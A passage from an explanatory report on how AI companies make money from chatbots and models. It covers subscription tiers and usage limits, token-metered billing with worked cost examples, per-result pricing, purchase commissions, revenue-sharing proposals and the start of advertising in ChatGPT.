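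On a social network, a fee also makes the product worse. Suppose ten friends share a group chat and the app starts charging a dollar a year. If two of them refuse to pay, the other eight must leave them out or move the chat to a free app. They will probably move, so the app will lose eight people who were willing to pay. Economists call it a network effect when a service's value to each user depends on how many others use it.

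Another drawback of charging people to avoid advertisements is that those who accept are often the ones advertisers most want to reach. In a hypothetical example, a network has 90 users who each bring in $2 a month from advertisers and 10 wealthier users who each bring in $20. It earns $380 a month, or $3.80 per user, so an ad-free version for $5 a month looks profitable. But if only the 10 wealthier users buy it, monthly revenue falls to $230.

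In rich countries the fee would have to be high. In 2023 Meta earned about $227 per monthly Facebook user in the United States and Canada, or $19 a month, including revenue from Instagram. An ad-free Facebook at that price would cost Americans about as much as ChatGPT's standard plan.

### Services that tried

WhatsApp, a messaging app, used to charge about a dollar a year after a free first year. It had about 400 million monthly users at the end of 2013, but its revenue that year was $10.2 million, or less than three cents per user. Facebook bought it in 2014 for about $22 billion. WhatsApp dropped the fee in 2016, explaining that many users had no bank card and worried about losing touch with friends when their free year ended.

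Two small companies have tried to sell web search without advertisements. Neeva, co-founded by Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, began charging $4.95 a month in 2021. It later added a free version, but closed its search engine in 2023. Its founders wrote that persuading people to pay had been easier than persuading them to try a new search engine.

Kagi, the other company, charges $5 a month for 300 searches or $10 for unlimited use. It had about 50,000 subscribers in mid-2025. If each paid $10 a month, Kagi would earn $6 million a year, about what Google's search business earned every 15 minutes in 2025. So a paid search engine can survive, but at a scale too small to affect Google.

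YouTube has done much better. It introduced an ad-free plan in 2015 at $9.99 a month, and by March 2025 its music and video plans had 125 million subscribers, including people on free trials. YouTube earned more than $60 billion in 2025, about $40 billion of it from advertising. The rest includes revenue from YouTube TV, a far more expensive package of television channels, so the ad-free plan earned only part of it. YouTube had more to sell than a search engine does, because its ads interrupt the video and its plan includes a music service similar to ones people already paid for.

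When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X, he planned to make it much less dependent on advertisers. The New York Times reported that he told investors to expect about $10 billion from subscriptions by 2028. X charges $8 a month for its main plan, which includes a blue tick and more prominent replies. In February 2026 X's head of product said that subscriptions had passed a run rate of $1 billion, about a fifth of Twitter's total revenue in 2021. Subscribers also get more use of Grok, a chatbot, so some of that money is for generative AI.

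In July 2023 the EU's highest court held that Meta must offer an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", to people who refuse to let it use their data for advertising. Meta responded four months later with an ad-free plan for Facebook and Instagram, priced at €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones, where Apple and Google take a commission.

The European Commission still objected. It said a newer competition law for the largest platforms also requires them to offer a free version that uses less of users' data, and it imposed the €200 million fine because Meta had not done so. By then Meta had cut the web price to €5.99. Meta's revenue per Facebook user in Europe was about $7.70 a month in the last quarter of 2023, which was less than the original price but more than the new one.

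### What a chatbot can charge for

The reasons for staying free are weaker for a chatbot. ChatGPT works just as well for someone whose friends don't use it, and a rival that gives away its most expensive model has to pay for every answer. An AI company also has something better to sell, because it can reserve its most capable model for people who cover the cost of running it. Google could hardly have kept its best search results for paying customers, since they cost no more to show than bad ones.

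OpenAI announced ChatGPT Plus in February 2023 for $20 a month. At first, subscribers got faster answers and access at busy times. The next month they also got GPT-4, a much better model than the one free users had. $20 a month became a common price for chatbots.

OpenAI then added a more expensive plan and a cheaper one. ChatGPT Pro, launched in December 2024 for $200, allows much heavier use. Anthropic has a similar range, with Claude Pro at $20 and Claude Max at $100 to $200, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The cheaper ChatGPT Go started in India in August 2025 for about $5 and reached the United States in January 2026 for $8. Go subscribers can use ChatGPT more than free users can but also see advertisements, so OpenAI can charge both the subscriber and the advertiser.

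Companies buy seats, which are subscriptions for individual employees. OpenAI launched its plan for small teams in January 2024 at $25 to $30 per person per month. Businesses also increasingly pay for the amount they use. Employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who uses Anthropic's business plan for work other than programming, according to the company's share-sale filing (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

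Free users have also gained more over time. On August 10, 2026, OpenAI removed the limit on how many text messages they could send, according to a column on the Chinese portal Sina (2026). The remaining reasons to pay for a subscription are stronger models, agents and higher limits on other features.

### How many people pay, and how much

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Its subscribers thus equaled about 8% of its weekly users. YouTube's 125 million subscribers were at most about 6% of its monthly users, though the share would be higher if measured against weekly users.

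OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February. OpenAI also had more than nine million paying business users then, which brings the total to at least 59 million, or about 6.6% of more than 900 million weekly users. The December figure includes business subscriptions, so comparing it with the February consumer figure alone would overstate the growth as a doubling. Compared with the combined February total, the number of subscribers grew by roughly 70% in nine months, and the paying share rose by less than two percentage points.

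Subscriptions brought in about $10 billion of OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue in 2025, based on figures in iTiger's *OpenAI Projects 220M Paid ChatGPT Users by 2030*. ChatGPT had 35 million paying users that July, so they paid an average of about $24 a month, which is plausible if most were on the $20 plan and a few were on more expensive ones.

The share has since fallen. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early November that business customers now brought in more than half of revenue, the Chinese financial news site JRJ (2026) reported. On that split, consumer subscriptions and advertising together bring in less than $5 billion a quarter. Some business revenue also comes from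 per-user subscriptions, so total subscription revenue could be somewhat higher.

OpenAI also expected its subscribers to move to cheaper plans. At the start of 2026, it forecast that Go would grow about 36-fold to 112 million subscribers during the year, while Plus would shrink by 80% to about nine million, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. That would mean Plus started the year with about 45 million subscribers and Go with about three million.

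At $20 a month for Plus and $5 to $8 for Go, those subscribers would have paid about $920 million a month at the start of the year. By the end of the year, 121 million people on the two plans would pay a total of $740 million to $1.08 billion a month. OpenAI would therefore have two and a half times as many subscribers but collect roughly the same total in fees, and any large gain in revenue would have to come from advertisements.

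The December count suggests that the move has been slower than OpenAI forecast. Even with business subscriptions included, OpenAI announced only "more than 100 million", and it has not said how many of these are consumers.

### When the best customers cost the most

A social network's most active users are its most profitable because they see the most advertisements. With a flat subscription fee, the heaviest users are the least profitable, since they pay the same as other subscribers but cost the company more to serve.

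Suppose three people pay $20 a month for the same chatbot. (The costs are invented.)

| Subscriber | Monthly use | Inference cost | Fee | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 short questions | $1 | $20 | $19 |
| Regular | 600 questions, some with long documents | $6 | $20 | $14 |
| Heavy | a coding agent for several hours a day | $80 | $20 | −$60 |
| Total | | $87 | $60 | −$27 |

Two of the three customers are profitable, but the company loses $27. Raising the fee to $30 may not help. If the light user cancels, the other two pay $60 and cost $86, so the company still loses $26 and has one fewer customer. The heavy user, who gets $80 of computing for $30, has no reason to leave.

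Gyms also charge a flat fee and rely on members who rarely come. A gym member's use is limited by the hours in a day, and a chatbot user's by how fast they can read and type. An agent can work without the user's attention, and one subscriber can run several at once, overnight. In April 2026 The Information reported that some users were moving from asking single questions to using coding tools such as Claude Code, and that the effect on costs was becoming more significant than the growth in users.

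A high price does not by itself make a subscription profitable, because an expensive plan attracts the people who intend to use it heavily. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it much more than expected.

The simplest response is to limit how much subscribers can use. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it let subscribers send the model 100 messages every four hours, and it soon lowered this to 25 every three hours. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to its existing limits for shorter periods. It said one person on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model use, and that the new limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

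If the company in the example caps use at $15 of computing and the heavy user accepts the cap, total costs fall to $22 and the company makes $38. If the heavy user instead moves to a $100 plan that allows the full $80 of computing, fees rise to $140 and the company makes $53. This helps explain why the most expensive plans mainly sell higher limits.

A message limit counts a one-line question the same as an hour of an agent's work, so some companies use credits instead, which expensive tasks use up faster. In June 2025 Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, changed its $20 plan from 500 requests a month to $20 worth of model use. Many customers ran out sooner than they expected and were charged extra. Cursor apologised within weeks and offered refunds. Credits match revenue to cost better than message limits do, but they make it harder for subscribers to tell what they have bought.

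Companies can also charge separately for the most expensive kinds of use. According to a programmer's post on DEV Community, Anthropic planned to limit Claude's flat fee to use by a person at the keyboard from June 15, 2026. Automated use would draw on a separate credit at the prices Anthropic charges developers. The analyst Morningstar interviewed expects subscriptions to give way to charges based on use. But a flat fee still works well for people who only ask questions, because few of them cost anywhere near $20 to serve.

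### How people choose between paying and seeing advertisements

An AI company that offers a version with advertisements may gain revenue from free users but lose it from subscribers. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, examined this trade-off in four online experiments with 1,063 people in total. They expected to find a compromise effect, the tendency to choose the middle option. For example, a diner who would order a $20 bottle of wine over a $40 one may order the $40 bottle if the list also has one for $80.

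In the first experiment, about 300 Americans imagined that ChatGPT was introducing new plans. One group chose between a limited free version and a full one for $20 a month. The other group could also choose a free version with the latest model and advertisements.

| Participants | Plans offered | Free | With advertisements | $20 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | two | 80% | not offered | 20% |
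| Free users | three | 20% | 73% | 7% |
| Subscribers | two | 12% | not offered | 88% |
| Subscribers | three | 6% | 55% | 39% |

When the version with advertisements was available, more than half of the subscribers chose it, and the share of free users willing to subscribe fell from 20% to 7%. A company that offers such a version might therefore lose future subscribers as well as current ones.

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla interpret this as a compromise effect, but people may have chosen the version with advertisements simply because it offered nearly everything in the $20 plan for free. A stricter test would keep the same option and make it the middle one by adding a more extreme plan, as with the $80 wine.

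The choices were also hypothetical, and there were only 49 subscribers. When free users chose between just two plans, 20% picked the $20 subscription, although they could already buy one in real life and had not. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which plan people prefer than of how many would pay.

The second experiment, with another 302 Americans, added a $10-a-month plan with advertisements and this time asked participants to rate how desirable each plan was. Free users liked the free plan and the free plan with advertisements about equally, with average ratings of 53 and 55. They rated the $20 plan 38 and the $10 plan 34. Subscribers preferred the $20 plan, at 72, and rated both plans with advertisements about 40.

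Rosendo-Rios and Shukla conclude that offering two plans with advertisements keeps subscribers from downgrading. They argue that a harder choice makes people stay with what they have. But they had also made the free version with advertisements worse than in their first experiment, by showing an advertisement after every search and removing access to new features. Either change could explain why subscribers lost interest in it, and so could asking them to rate a plan instead of choosing one.

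The other two experiments tested the advertisements themselves on British participants, using an imitation of ChatGPT. Text, pictures and still images from videos made no difference to how people rated the search experience. In the last experiment, people watched videos they could not skip. When the videos delayed the answers, 30-second ones led to better ratings than six-second ones (2.46 against 2.16). Rosendo-Rios and Shukla suggest that a very short interruption irritates people without telling them anything. When people watched the videos before or after all their searches, six-second ones got the highest rating of all, 2.85, against 1.94 for 30-second ones.

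OpenAI's forecast for 2026 partly matches these results. The company expected most Plus subscribers to accept advertisements for a lower price, as more than half of the participants did in the first experiment. But it expected them to choose Go, which combines a fee with advertisements, and that combination had the lowest average rating in the second experiment. The participants were Americans, for whom the difference between $10 and $20 a month is fairly small. In India, where Go started, $20 a month is a much larger share of most people's income, and a $5 plan may be the only one they would consider.

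## Fees for tokens, for finished work and for sales

Unlike subscribers, most businesses that build on a language model pay by the token, much as they pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour. Metered use brought Anthropic $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

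Some companies charge for finished work instead, or take a commission on what people buy through a chatbot. Another proposal is to give developers the models for free in return for a share of their revenue.

### How a metered bill adds up

A metered bill has two main parts, input (everything the model reads) and output (everything it writes). Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic sells to the general public, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Output costs more because a model can read a long text all at once but has to write its answer one token at a time.

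Many models also generate reasoning text before they answer, and the customer may never see all of it. Anthropic charges for this reasoning as output, as eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) points out. A two-line answer can therefore cost as much as a two-page one if the reasoning before it is long enough.

A model processes each request separately, so a program that continues a conversation has to send the whole conversation again. To avoid processing the same text twice, the AI company can store the results in a cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. On most of its models, each reuse costs 10% of the normal price, so caching saves money the first time the program reuses the text. On Fable 5.2, each reuse costs 2.5% of the normal price, or $0.20 per million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026).

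Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic's rate card for the previous version, Fable 5.1, halves every price for batch processing, which returns results later. The discount makes sense because the chips can answer many requests in one pass through the model, and a provider that can choose when to run requests can fill each pass. Customers in a hurry can pay double to have Fable 5.2 write up to 2.5 times faster.

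Two invented jobs for Fable 5.2 show how much bills can differ. In the first, someone asks a question in a chat. The model reads 2,000 tokens, uses 1,500 for reasoning and writes a 500-token answer, or roughly 375 words.

In the second, a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 100 steps. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens and gets back 1,000 tokens of results, such as error messages from a test. The text it has to read therefore grows by 2,000 tokens per step, and over the whole task it reads

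100 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 11.9 million tokens

Only 218,000 of these are new. The rest are text it has read before, which it can take from the cache.

| Item | Price per million tokens | Chat answer | Cost | Coding task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $8 | 2,000 | $0.016 | none | none |
| Input stored in the cache | $10 | none | none | 218,000 | $2.18 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.20 | none | none | 11,682,000 | $2.34 |
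| Output, including reasoning | $40 | 2,000 | $0.080 | 100,000 | $4.00 |
| Total | | 4,000 | $0.096 | 12,000,000 | $8.52 |

The coding task uses 3,000 times as many tokens as the chat answer and costs about 90 times as much. The coding task would cost $99.20 without the cache. The chat answer would cost 3.6 cents without reasoning, instead of 9.6 cents.

Because the agent rereads a longer text at every step, the bill grows faster than the number of steps. If the agent makes a mistake and needs 200 steps instead of 100, the task costs $20.86, nearly two and a half times as much. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) argues for this reason that the price per token is almost useless for judging the cost of a task. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which the model cost an average of $26.54 per task, three times as much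 as the invented 100-step task.

### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

The next table shows what the same coding task would cost on five Claude models that Anthropic released within about five months, if each model needed the same number of tokens. In practice, the token counts would probably differ.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output | Coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $19.41 |
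| Opus 5 | July | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $9.70 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $10.65 |
| Opus 5.5 | by October | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $5.43 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $8.52 |

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it described the model as close to Fable 5 in ability at half the price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* had announced Fable 5 on June 9, so the price of roughly that level of ability halved in about six weeks. Opus 5.5 then cut the price of this task by a further 44%. Rijo reports that Anthropic's share-sale filing puts the saving for customers at about 40% per task. Most of that saving may come from cached input, whose price fell by 60%, while the main prices fell by 20%.

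Token prices have fallen more over a longer period. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023. Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet 5.5, a far better model, costs $2 and $10. PitchBook notes that a price list can't show whether cuts like these come from lower costs or from the seller's willingness to lose money.

Subscribers do not automatically benefit from cheaper tokens. A developer who writes as paddo priced ten days of personal coding sessions on Fable 5 and found that cached input made up 67% of the cost. Customers billed by the token therefore saved a lot when Fable 5.1 cut the price of cached input by three quarters. The discount did not apply to subscriptions, and *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) describes complaints from subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan that the new model used up their five-hour allowance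 in 15 to 20 minutes.

Customers have responded to lower prices by using far more. Those who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 over the same period (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Some of that growth comes from companies giving Claude to more of their staff, so it overstates the rise in spending per person.

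If a seller cuts its prices by 20%, customers have to use 25% more tokens for its revenue to stay the same. So far, Anthropic's usage has grown more than enough to make up for its price cuts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Usage may not always grow this much. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost of their usage.

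### Can customers check the meter?

The seller of tokens also counts them, and the customer has little means of checking. Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues examined this problem in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025). A model can produce the same word with different numbers of tokens. It might write "unbelievable" as three tokens or as five, and the customer sees the same word either way. A dishonest seller could therefore report five tokens when the model used three.

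Velasco and colleagues considered a seller who has to show the customer how the model divided its answer into tokens. Inventing a longer division that still looks plausible is hard to do perfectly, but they built a simple program that did it well enough to overcharge customers significantly, and it cost less to run than it brought in. This shows that sellers have an incentive and a way to overcharge, but it doesn't show that any of them do. The researchers propose charging by the character instead, because customers can count characters themselves.

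Charging by the character wouldn't help with hidden reasoning, because the customer can't count characters the seller doesn't show. In the chat example, reasoning makes up 1,500 of the 2,000 output tokens. Researchers have proposed ways for an outside auditor to check the count without publishing the reasoning, but customers today mostly rely on the seller's reputation.

Customers can pay more for the same text even when a company counts tokens honestly and doesn't raise its price per token. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the price per token the same but warned that a new way of dividing text could turn the same input into up to 35% more tokens. Each company divides text in its own way, which also makes their prices difficult to compare.

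A related worry is that customers might pay for one model and get an answer from a cheaper one. Fable 5 passed some requests on sensitive subjects to the less capable Opus 4.8, but Finout reports that Anthropic told users when this happened and charged them the lower price. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove which model produced an answer, though the company has no plans to use it in its own service, according to Sacra.

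### Where Anthropic's revenue comes from

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The adjusted margin in the table excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
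| First | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn | −13% |
| Second | $11.6bn | $1.0bn | 19% |
| Third | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Computing rented at short notice costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. Adjusted profit was slightly higher than in the second quarter, even though sales were much higher.

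Most of the revenue comes from large customers. The five largest provided about 25% of it in the first nine months, though none provided more than 10%. Their combined share had fallen to 21% by the third quarter. Over the 12 months to September, the 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000 brought in 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, including individual subscribers, who averaged about $230 each.

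Google's early advertising business had about 150,000 advertisers, so losing any one of them would hardly have affected its revenue. Anthropic's revenue could change noticeably if one large software company switched to a different AI model. Contracts offer limited protection. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for a single quarter. The analyst Morningstar interviewed called the revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of revenue, so enforcing those rules could reduce its sales.

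Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where companies can pay for Claude on the same bill as their other computing. ModelIndex.ai's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same price for the model on these marketplaces as from Anthropic directly. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, published before the filing became public, explained that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. Alphabet treats advertising on its partners' websites in much the same way.

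These payments resemble Overture's traffic acquisition costs and carry a similar risk, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude alongside other models, including their own.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four would be $68 billion, and it earned about $35 billion over the 12 months to September. The way Anthropic calculates its run rate helps explain the gap. According to a definition quoted by Willison (2026), it multiplies the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, which assumes that metered sales will stay at the same level for a year.

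Investors accepted the risk. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering in history, and the shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The offering raised more than twice what customers had paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months.

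OpenAI has been moving in the same direction but earns less from businesses than Anthropic does. Businesses provided more than half of OpenAI's $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic's metered revenue alone was probably about $13 billion that quarter, if the nine-month split between metered and other revenue held. The gap may be smaller than it looks if OpenAI counts only its own share of what it sells through Microsoft.

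OpenAI doesn't regularly publish its revenue from developers, who pay by the token, as Anthropic's do. In January 2026 Sam Altman wrote that this business had added more than $1 billion of annualised revenue in a month. OpenAI has since cut prices to attract developers. In one week in August, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by number of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. These rankings are a poor guide to revenue because cheaper tokens make a high rank easier to reach.

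### Charging for a finished result

A shop that wants to answer customers' questions has no use for tokens as such. Since 2023, Intercom, a customer service software company, has charged $0.99 for each request that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. If a member of staff has to step in, the shop doesn't pay. Zendesk, a competitor, announced a similar scheme in 2024, and Sierra, a newer company, charges for results such as talking a customer out of cancelling a subscription.

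Suppose each attempt costs the seller 30 cents in computing. The table compares the $0.99 fee with a metered price of 40 cents per attempt, for two shops with 100 requests each. The second shop's help pages are out of date, so the agent often has nothing useful to tell people. (All the figures except the $0.99 are invented.)

| | Agent resolves 60 | Agent resolves 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per result: seller's margin | $29.40 | −$5.25 |
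| Fee per result: shop's cost per resolved request | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| Metered: seller's margin | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Metered: shop's cost per resolved request | $0.67 | $1.60 |

The seller breaks even when the success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the fee, or about 30% here. It earns more than it would from metered pricing only if the agent resolves more than about 40% of requests. Below 30%, it loses more money the more requests it handles, and the low success rate may have a cause that only the shop can fix. Shops with easy questions may also choose metered pricing because it is cheaper for them, leaving the seller to answer the hard questions for a fee per resolved request.

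Defining success is harder than counting clicks. Intercom counts a request as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Some of those who leave have their answer, but others have given up. A seller paid this way has some reason to make it tedious to reach a person. The business buying the service could insist on confirmation, but then the seller wouldn't be paid for helping satisfied customers who don't bother to reply.

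Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, chose a unit that was easier to count. When it launched its Agentforce agents in October 2024, it charged $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem. Some customers found that too expensive for simple jobs. In May 2025 Salesforce added a price of ten cents per agent action, which is closer to charging for usage than for results.

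Companies that make the models still mostly charge by the token. Their customers use the models for thousands of different things, and the companies usually can't see how the work turned out. A programmer may accept an agent's code because it passes the tests and discover a month later that it is a mess. Besides charging for tokens, Anthropic now charges developers who run agents on its computers $0.08 for each hour an agent is active.

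Other companies often take on the risk that the model companies avoid. In 2024 Intercom ran Fin on Claude, so it was buying tokens and selling resolutions, much as GoTo bought visitors and sold clicks. Because Intercom had customers in many trades, it could predict its average success rate much better than a single shop could. It also stood to gain from falling token prices. If the cost of an attempt in the example falls from 30 cents to 18, the seller's margin on the first shop rises from $29.40 to $41.40, as long as competitors don't force down the $0.99 price per resolution. A company that charges by the token passes such savings on to its customers and has to hope they will buy more.

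Model companies may eventually try charging for outcomes. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that this would be one way for the company to share in the value of work such as drug discovery. The sums could be large, but a new drug takes many years to reach patients, and the drug company could dispute how much the model had contributed.

### Commissions on purchases

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy things without leaving ChatGPT. It began with sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, and OpenAI planned to add more than a million shops that use Shopify's software. Buyers paid nothing extra, but sellers owed OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase, reportedly 4% for Shopify merchants. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT recommended.

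In March 2026 OpenAI said the first version of checkout inside ChatGPT had not been flexible enough, and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Only a small number of Shopify's merchants had started selling through it by then. A Walmart executive told Wired that people were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site.

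Online shops benefit from having customers on their own pages, where they can suggest other products, apply loyalty discounts and keep customers' details. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its AI browser from shopping on Amazon for users.

Search engines and social networks had already found commissions on sales hard to sustain. Google charged commissions on purchases through its shopping service until July 2020, when it dropped them to attract more sellers, and it closed the checkout in 2023. Meta used to take 5% of most sales through its checkout on Facebook and Instagram, but in 2025 it began sending American buyers to the sellers' websites instead. Facebook's 30% cut of game purchases worked better because Facebook controlled the sale.

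Even a successful commission may earn less than advertising. A 4% commission on a $100 pair of shoes is $4, while the invented shoe shop at the start paid $20 in advertising for each sale and could have afforded $30. A single commission rate has to be low enough for sellers with thin margins, such as electronics shops, whereas in an auction each seller offers what a customer is worth to it. A $4 commission would pay for about 80 chat answers like the one above at the list price of Opus 5.5, so a chatbot that gives many answers for each sale would need another source of revenue.

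### A share of developers' revenue

Developers who pay by the token have to pay from the first day, whether or not anyone buys the finished app. *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) proposes that AI companies provide their models for free and take 20% to 30% of the revenue from the apps that developers build. This would mainly benefit developers without capital, particularly in poorer countries. Every app would have to use the AI company's payment system, because otherwise the company couldn't tell how much it was owed.

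The paper includes a simple model. A developer puts in effort *e*, which brings in revenue of *e* and also generates *e* requests to the language model. The effort costs the developer *e*²/2. If the AI company takes a share *α* of revenue, the developer's profit is

(1 − *α*)*e* − *e*²/2

which is highest when *e* = 1 − *α*. The more the company takes, the less the developer works. If each request costs the company *c*, its own profit is

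(1 − *α*)(*α* − *c*)

and the share that maximises this is *α* = (1 + *c*)/2.

This formula gives the company more than the proposed 20% to 30%, because it would want half of the app's revenue even if computing cost nothing. If computing costs 20 cents for each dollar of revenue, it would want 60%. A 25% share would leave it only five cents after that cost, and it would lose money if computing cost more than 25 cents. App stores can operate on a commission of 30% or less because handling another sale costs them very little.

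In the model, revenue sharing also has no advantage over token fees. If the company instead charges a price *t* per request, the developer chooses *e* = 1 − *t* and the company earns (1 − *t*)(*t* − *c*), which are the same equations with *t* in place of *α*. Any advantage has to come from things the example leaves out, above all that a new developer doesn't know whether the app will sell and may have no money to find out. Free credits for new developers would also address that problem, at a more predictable cost.

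A developer with free tokens could send every trivial question to the most expensive model, or run an agent for 200 steps where 100 would do, and pay nothing for the waste. Requests could then grow faster than revenue, whereas in the example they rise together. The AI company would have to limit free use, and developers who needed more would again pay by the token.

### Search licences or cloud computing?

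Selling access to a model partly resembles Google's earliest business, licensing its search engine to other websites. In both, one company's technology answers questions under another company's name. But Google never earned much from licensing compared with advertising.

Google's advertisers paid to reach people who were searching, but much of what Anthropic sells has no such audience. When an agent reads error messages overnight, for example, nobody is there to see an ad, so the company that assigned the work has to pay. That company's budget is also larger than a website's budget for search, because it can compare the bill for programming or legal work with the salaries of the people who would otherwise do it.

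Cloud computing is the closer match, and Tchuente Mondjo traces token prices directly to it. Amazon began renting out computing power by the hour in 2006. Like Anthropic, it charged customers for what they used and cut its prices repeatedly while their bills grew. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of about $129 billion in 2025 and kept roughly 35% of it as operating profit, so charging by use can support a very profitable company without advertising.

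But cloud customers find it hard to leave. They store their data with one provider and write their software around its tools, and moving can take years. Switching between language models is often much easier. According to Sacra, many companies use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work to whichever is better at the time. Sacra also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Customers can also run models with published weights. The coding company Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

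Anthropic rents most of its computing from companies that sell Claude to their own customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore earn money from Anthropic twice, by renting it the computers that run the model and by taking a share of the sale. They also own the part of the business that customers find hard to leave. Anthropic will have a cloud company's pricing, but it may not have the same margins unless its models stay better than the alternatives or its agents become as hard to replace as a company's database.

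## Advertising in chatbot answers

More than a billion people a week type their own questions into ChatGPT, which gives advertisers an audience that an agent reading error messages overnight does not. Only about 8% of those people pay. Fortune (2026) reported that on January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced it would show ads below ChatGPT's answers to American users of the free version and the $8 Go plan. Sam Altman said the reason was that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it, according to Fastline Marketing Group's *What the platform launched, what observers found*.

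### From displays to clicks in three months

OpenAI began its American test on February 9. It showed ads only to logged-in adults and kept them away from conversations about subjects such as health and politics. Free users could turn the ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

At first OpenAI charged for ads only by the number of times they were displayed, as Google had in 2000, and sold them directly to a small group of advertisers. It charged about $60 per thousand displays, compared with $10 to $15 for the first version of AdWords. After six weeks, the test had more than $100 million in annualized revenue and over 600 advertisers, according to Babu's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). OpenAI was still showing few ads. Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026)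 reported that about 85% of Free and Go users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on any given day.

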